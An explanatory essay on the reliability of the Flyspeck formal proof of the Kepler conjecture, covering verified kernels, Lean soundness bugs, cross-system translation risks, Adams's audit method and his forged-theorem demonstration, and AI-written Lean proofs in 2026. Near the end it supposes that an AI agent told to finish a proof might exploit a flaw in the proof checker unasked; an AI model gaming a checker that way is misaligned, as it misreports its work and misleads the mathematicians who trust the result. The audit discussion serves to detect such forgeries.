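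Kumar and colleagues also produced a kernel that runs. They rewrote HOL Light's kernel functions in higher-order logic, following the OCaml closely, and proved that these functions correctly implement the logic's inference rules. A program then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language whose meaning is itself defined in logic, and proved each translation faithful. But the team had not yet proved that other CakeML code could not forge a theorem, which is the central guarantee of the LCF approach.

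Candle is a complete proof assistant modelled on HOL Light. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes a theorem, covering the machine code the processor runs, that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. Users type much the same commands as in HOL Light, and the CakeML compiler turns them into machine code during the session. The guarantee applies to theorems that the kernel prints through a special output channel, along with the definitions and axioms they depend on. A program could still display a false statement on the screen by other means.

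Nobody appears to have run Flyspeck on Candle. CakeML's web page *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* mentions no such run. Most scripts containing tactic proofs need no changes, according to the README in Candle's code repository, but Candle supports only part of HOL Light's basic libraries and lacks some features of OCaml. Since Flyspeck's scripts are OCaml programs, many might need rewriting.

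Flyspeck ran on Harrison's OCaml kernel, so the work on Candle supports Flyspeck's result only indirectly. It is good evidence that the logic is sound and that a kernel written this way can implement it correctly, but it does not show that the OCaml compiler or the 400 lines of Harrison's kernel are free of errors. The work also relies on HOL4, which nobody has verified in the same way. Kumar and colleagues answer that other programs can check the proofs exported from HOL4, so nobody has to trust HOL4.

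### How much doubt remains?

Harrison wrote in 2006 that experience clearly showed the usual proof checkers to be far more reliable than proofs by hand, but he acknowledged that they sometimes had bugs. At least once, someone had announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, and the "solution" turned out to depend on a bug.

Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, thinks people worry about the wrong errors. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and Mark Adams, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams thought the risk from the kernel was small, but noted that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some stage run into trouble with operations such as substitution.

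Kubota quotes Makarius Wenzel, a leading developer of Isabelle, as writing in 2016 that it is wrong to assume any LCF-style prover is "100% correct". Kubota also reports Wenzel's objection that HOL Light's kernel may be provably safe, but OCaml is not.

These views are compatible. For a kernel bug to have invalidated Flyspeck's proof, the formalisers would have had to trigger it by accident while trying to prove a false statement. They were following a detailed proof that people had already worked through, so the bug would also have had to coincide with a mistake in that proof. This combination is much less likely than the existence of a bug.

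Someone who deliberately looks for a bug is much more likely to find one. In July 2026, the developers of Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1. Ramana Kumar, who had led the verification of HOL Light's logic, found the other. He used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and published it on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", and the developers released a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

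Kumar's bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, a complicated way of defining data such as lists and trees. HOL Light's kernel has no rules for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler types, so a mistake in that code would make the construction fail. HOL Light could still have other bugs. Paulson, writing about the Lean bug in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, noted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knew another would turn up tomorrow.

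HOL Light has at least had a lot of scrutiny. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) said it had "survived particularly intense audits" when he pointed out that people were now letting language models write proofs for it.

A second, separately written checker protects well against accidental errors, because both programs would have to go wrong on the same step. Adams's replay of Flyspeck proofs in HOL Zero, a proof assistant he wrote himself, offers this protection. A second checker protects less well against deliberate attacks. Kumar's false disproof also passed Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and a different bug in Nanoda at once.

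## What did Flyspeck still leave for people to check?

Even with a perfect kernel, people would have had to check that separately proved results matched, because no single run of HOL Light proved the Kepler conjecture outright. The main run proves that the conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Hales and colleagues proved the inequalities in hundreds of other HOL Light sessions and the completeness of the list in Isabelle.

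### The main session

The main session covers the text part and the linear programs. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams counts about 1.3 billion basic inferences for the text part, including about 175 million from Harrison's multivariate analysis library. An ordinary computer needs about five hours for the text part and another 15 for the linear programs.

There are 43,078 linear programs, and for each one HOL Light has to confirm that no numbers satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here is a simplified version of an example that Hales and colleagues give:

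x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5

Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first eliminates y and gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is at most about 4.82, which contradicts x ≥ 5. External programs find multipliers such as 1.42, and HOL Light does only the multiplying and adding. If a multiplier were wrong, there would be no contradiction and the proof would fail, so nobody has to check the external programs.

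### Six hundred sessions for the inequalities

The nonlinear inequalities took much more computing. The team proved them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. On that interval arctan x lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not prove that it is positive. Hales and colleagues get a narrower range, from 0.108 to 0.927, by using the function's value at 1.5 and bounds on its first two derivatives. If the narrower range still included zero, the program would divide the interval and try again on each part.

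A processor does this arithmetic in hardware, but HOL Light has to derive every sum and product as a theorem. Solovyev's program therefore first used fast ordinary arithmetic to find a suitable subdivision, and HOL Light then proved the inequality on each part. Checking all the inequalities still took about 5,000 processor-hours, or almost seven months on one processor. The team split them into more than 23,000 smaller inequalities and checked these in about 600 sessions on Microsoft's Azure cloud in July and August 2014.

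A HOL Light session cannot import a theorem from another session, because its kernel accepts only theorems it has derived itself. To combine the results, the team modified HOL Light to accept a theorem without proof if it finds the theorem's fingerprint on disk. The fingerprint is a short code, an MD5 hash, computed from the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it. If two sessions had defined the same function differently, their theorems might look identical, but the fingerprints would differ and the modified program would reject the import.

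The team used this version only to assemble the inequalities, but that use makes the combined theorem depend on more than Harrison's kernel. Anyone who could write to the disk could have added a fingerprint without proving anything, so a sceptic has to inspect the modified code and confirm that the fingerprints came from genuine runs.

### The translation from Isabelle

Bauer and Nipkow's theorem in Isabelle states that every tame graph appears in a list of 18,762 graphs. To prove it, Isabelle searches through about two billion graphs. This takes only a few hours, because Isabelle translates the search into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the result. HOL Light's kernel has no rule for accepting a program's result in this way.

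Hales translated the statement of the Isabelle theorem into HOL Light by hand, along with all the definitions it uses, and the main session takes it as an assumption. Assuming a theorem proved in the other system is not a problem in itself, because the two systems' logics are so similar. The statement also involves only finite collections of graphs, so in principle one could write it out as a huge formula of "and", "or" and "not", which would be true in both systems or in neither. The risk is that the HOL Light version does not mean the same as the Isabelle version.

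Some translation mistakes would be harmless. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" were too strict, the assumption would still be true, because it would cover fewer graphs than Bauer and Nipkow's theorem. An overly strict definition could, however, make the main session's proof that any counterexample produces a tame graph fail. If the definition were too loose, the proof would assume that the list contained graphs that the Isabelle search had never covered. The graph of a real counterexample could then be missing from the list, and neither program would report an error.

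Hales calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The 2017 account also describes it as the greatest vulnerability, but notes that the work was rote and required no mathematical reasoning.

The definition of a planar graph caused further trouble. In the Isabelle proof, a graph counts as planar if a particular algorithm can generate it. Hales had designed the algorithm around 1993, without formal proof in mind, and it had since been translated from Java to ML to Isabelle to HOL Light. He had to prove in HOL Light that this definition agreed with the one used in the rest of the proof, which he found very unpleasant.

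In unpublished work from 2018, Wiedijk, Harrison and Solovyev took steps towards proving the classification in HOL Light itself. Wiedijk produced an automatic translation from Isabelle to OCaml, and Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Solovyev then wrote a tool that computes with such definitions quickly while still passing every step through the kernel. His experiments suggest that the whole classification would take about 3,000 hours, less time than the inequalities took. When Hales described this work in September 2022, the parts were still being merged, and someone still needed to check that Harrison's definitions agreed with Hales's.

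### Why audit a formal proof?

Adams argues that an independent expert should audit any major formal proof and should assume that the people who wrote it may have cheated. Flyspeck's contributors had a possible motive to cheat, because Hales divided the text part into about 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each formal proof. He reran every script before accepting it and allowed no new axioms, but contributors could otherwise write whatever code they liked.

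Adams altered a real Flyspeck lemma about angles to show how someone could cheat. He changed a square in the formula to a fourth power, which made the lemma false, and HOL Light still accepted it. He used a function in Flyspeck's own files that calls `Obj.magic`, an undocumented OCaml feature that overrides the type system and so bypasses the kernel's protection of theorems. He added one short line and a call to this function to disguise ordinary data as the "theorem" x⁴ = x², which he then used to complete the proof. He printed the altered script in his paper as a puzzle and asked whether a project manager would notice the change in one of many 5,000-line files.

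HOL Light's display can also mislead readers. The system allows any text as a variable name, so Adams named one `!y. y`, which looks like the start of a statement about every y. He then proved the trivial theorem that some x equals this variable, which reads on screen as the false statement that some x equals every y.

Adams therefore recommends examining the end result instead of reading the scripts. His audit has three stages:

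1. Run the original scripts and identify the final theorem.
2. Record the basic inferences and replay them all in one session of a more trustworthy proof assistant.
3. In that second system, inspect the display settings, the axioms, and the final theorem with every definition it depends on.

A forged theorem has no inferences behind it, so it cannot pass the second stage. Adams's altered lemma would fail earlier, when the recording version of HOL Light ran the script.

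The third stage requires human judgement, and much of what the auditor has to judge comes from HOL Light's libraries. A mistake in the definition of π or of distance, for example, would change the meaning of the Kepler statement. Hales and colleagues help by providing a theorem that lists familiar properties of the notions in the statement. For π, it states that for every n, the sum

1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1)

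differs from π/4 by at most 1/(2n + 3). Only one number has this property, so a reader can be sure that HOL Light's π is the usual one without studying how the library defines it.

### What the rechecks covered

Adams tried his method on the text part of Flyspeck. Running and recording the proof took about seven hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files. Replaying the recording took about six hours in HOL Zero and just over half an hour in a stripped-down HOL Light. Both systems displayed the expected theorem, and HOL Zero listed no new axioms.

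Adams's successful replay in HOL Zero is excellent evidence that the text part of the proof contains no forged theorems and does not depend on a bug in HOL Light. But the replayed theorem assumes the results of all three computer calculations, including those of the linear programs, which the main session had proved. The replay provides no evidence about the calculations, the fingerprints or the translation from Isabelle, so Hales and colleagues' claim that it "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof" is too strong for Flyspeck as a whole.

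Adams calls his work a partial audit, and says it cannot count as a proper one because he had been involved in Flyspeck. He examined the formal Kepler statement and the definition of a packing, but only named the other definitions that an auditor would need to review. He did not review the three assumptions, which expand into enormous expressions.

In October 2014, other people ran the inequality calculations a second time at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The run took six days on 60 processors, or about 9,370 processor-hours, and gave identical results. A repeat run can reveal a hardware fault or a missing file, but it would reproduce any mistake in the definitions. Hales reports that at least three groups have checked every part of Flyspeck: the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban is one of the official account's 22 authors, so the referee is the only clear outsider.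 Hales does not say whether the referee compared the Isabelle definitions with the HOL Light ones.

For a full audit, someone would first have to rework the classification so that a proof assistant could export it. Adams thought that importing the 600 inequality sessions into a single HOL Light session might then take a month of processing. If the import proved impossible, people would have to review the connections between the sessions.

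### Errors in the original proof

The formalisers corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the original text. The 1998 proof assumed without loss of generality that certain regions were simple polygons, but the argument for this was incomplete. In 2009 Hales, Harrison and other colleagues published the missing argument, which takes up about 13 pages. They had noticed the gap while preparing the blueprint proof, so they apparently found it by spelling out the argument, not through a failed check in HOL Light.

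Bauer and Nipkow's work uncovered a bug in Hales's Java program for listing tame graphs, in a shortcut that exploits symmetry. The original calculation never ran the faulty code, so its list was correct, but the bug caused an early draft of the blueprint proof to miss two graphs. Extra graphs only add work, but a missing graph leaves a gap in the proof because the linear programs can rule out only the graphs on the list.

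Flyspeck did not verify the original 1998 proof, even with these corrections. The blueprint proof divides space differently, replaces planar graphs with purely combinatorial objects, and uses a completely different collection of inequalities. The formal proof establishes that the Kepler conjecture is true, but the 300 pages of the original proof and the accompanying code could still contain other errors.

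### Formal proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI agents wrote formal proofs many times longer than Flyspeck within days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete formal proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running a Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August. The only mathematical input from people was an occasional high-level instruction from the researcher Tianyi Peng.

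The Fermat proof avoids Flyspeck's main weakness because it is entirely in Lean and leaves no assumptions for another system to prove. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, adds that the proof contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A program also confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. These checks cover two of Adams's main concerns, hidden axioms and a wrong final statement.

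Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had started a multi-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, reviewed the agents' proof and agreed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents followed a simplified version of the correct proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

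By November, Martin (2026) had reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the formal proof. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the theorem with the new models took 30 hours. At that pace, agents could plausibly rebuild Flyspeck's graph classification in HOL Light too, although the long computation would remain.

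Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every step.

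As with Flyspeck, the work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues took a different approach in their formal proof. Axiom consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification depends on, and is making a list of the errata available.

Nobody will read 43 million lines of proof scripts, so Adams's advice to examine the end result matters even more for these proofs. Lean users can also replay a proof in another checker. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a forum thread named after an earlier paper by Adams, Chow (2025) asked how to do this, and other users pointed to a tool that exports Lean proofs to checkers such as Nanoda. Chow also worried that a later change to a Mathlib definition could alter what a theorem means. Floris van Doorn replied that each project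 records the version of Mathlib it uses.

Adams's rule about assuming bad faith also matters more in practice now. He needed detailed knowledge of OCaml to forge a theorem in HOL Light, but Kumar used AI to produce the false disproof that both Lean and Nanoda accepted in July 2026. An AI agent told to finish a proof might find such a flaw in a proof checker without anyone asking it to.

How much people have to read also depends on the theorem. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires definitions of sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type and 26 exceptional groups, among others. If one of these definitions mistakenly included extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians think. Lean would still accept the proof, so finding the mistake would take someone who knows the groups.
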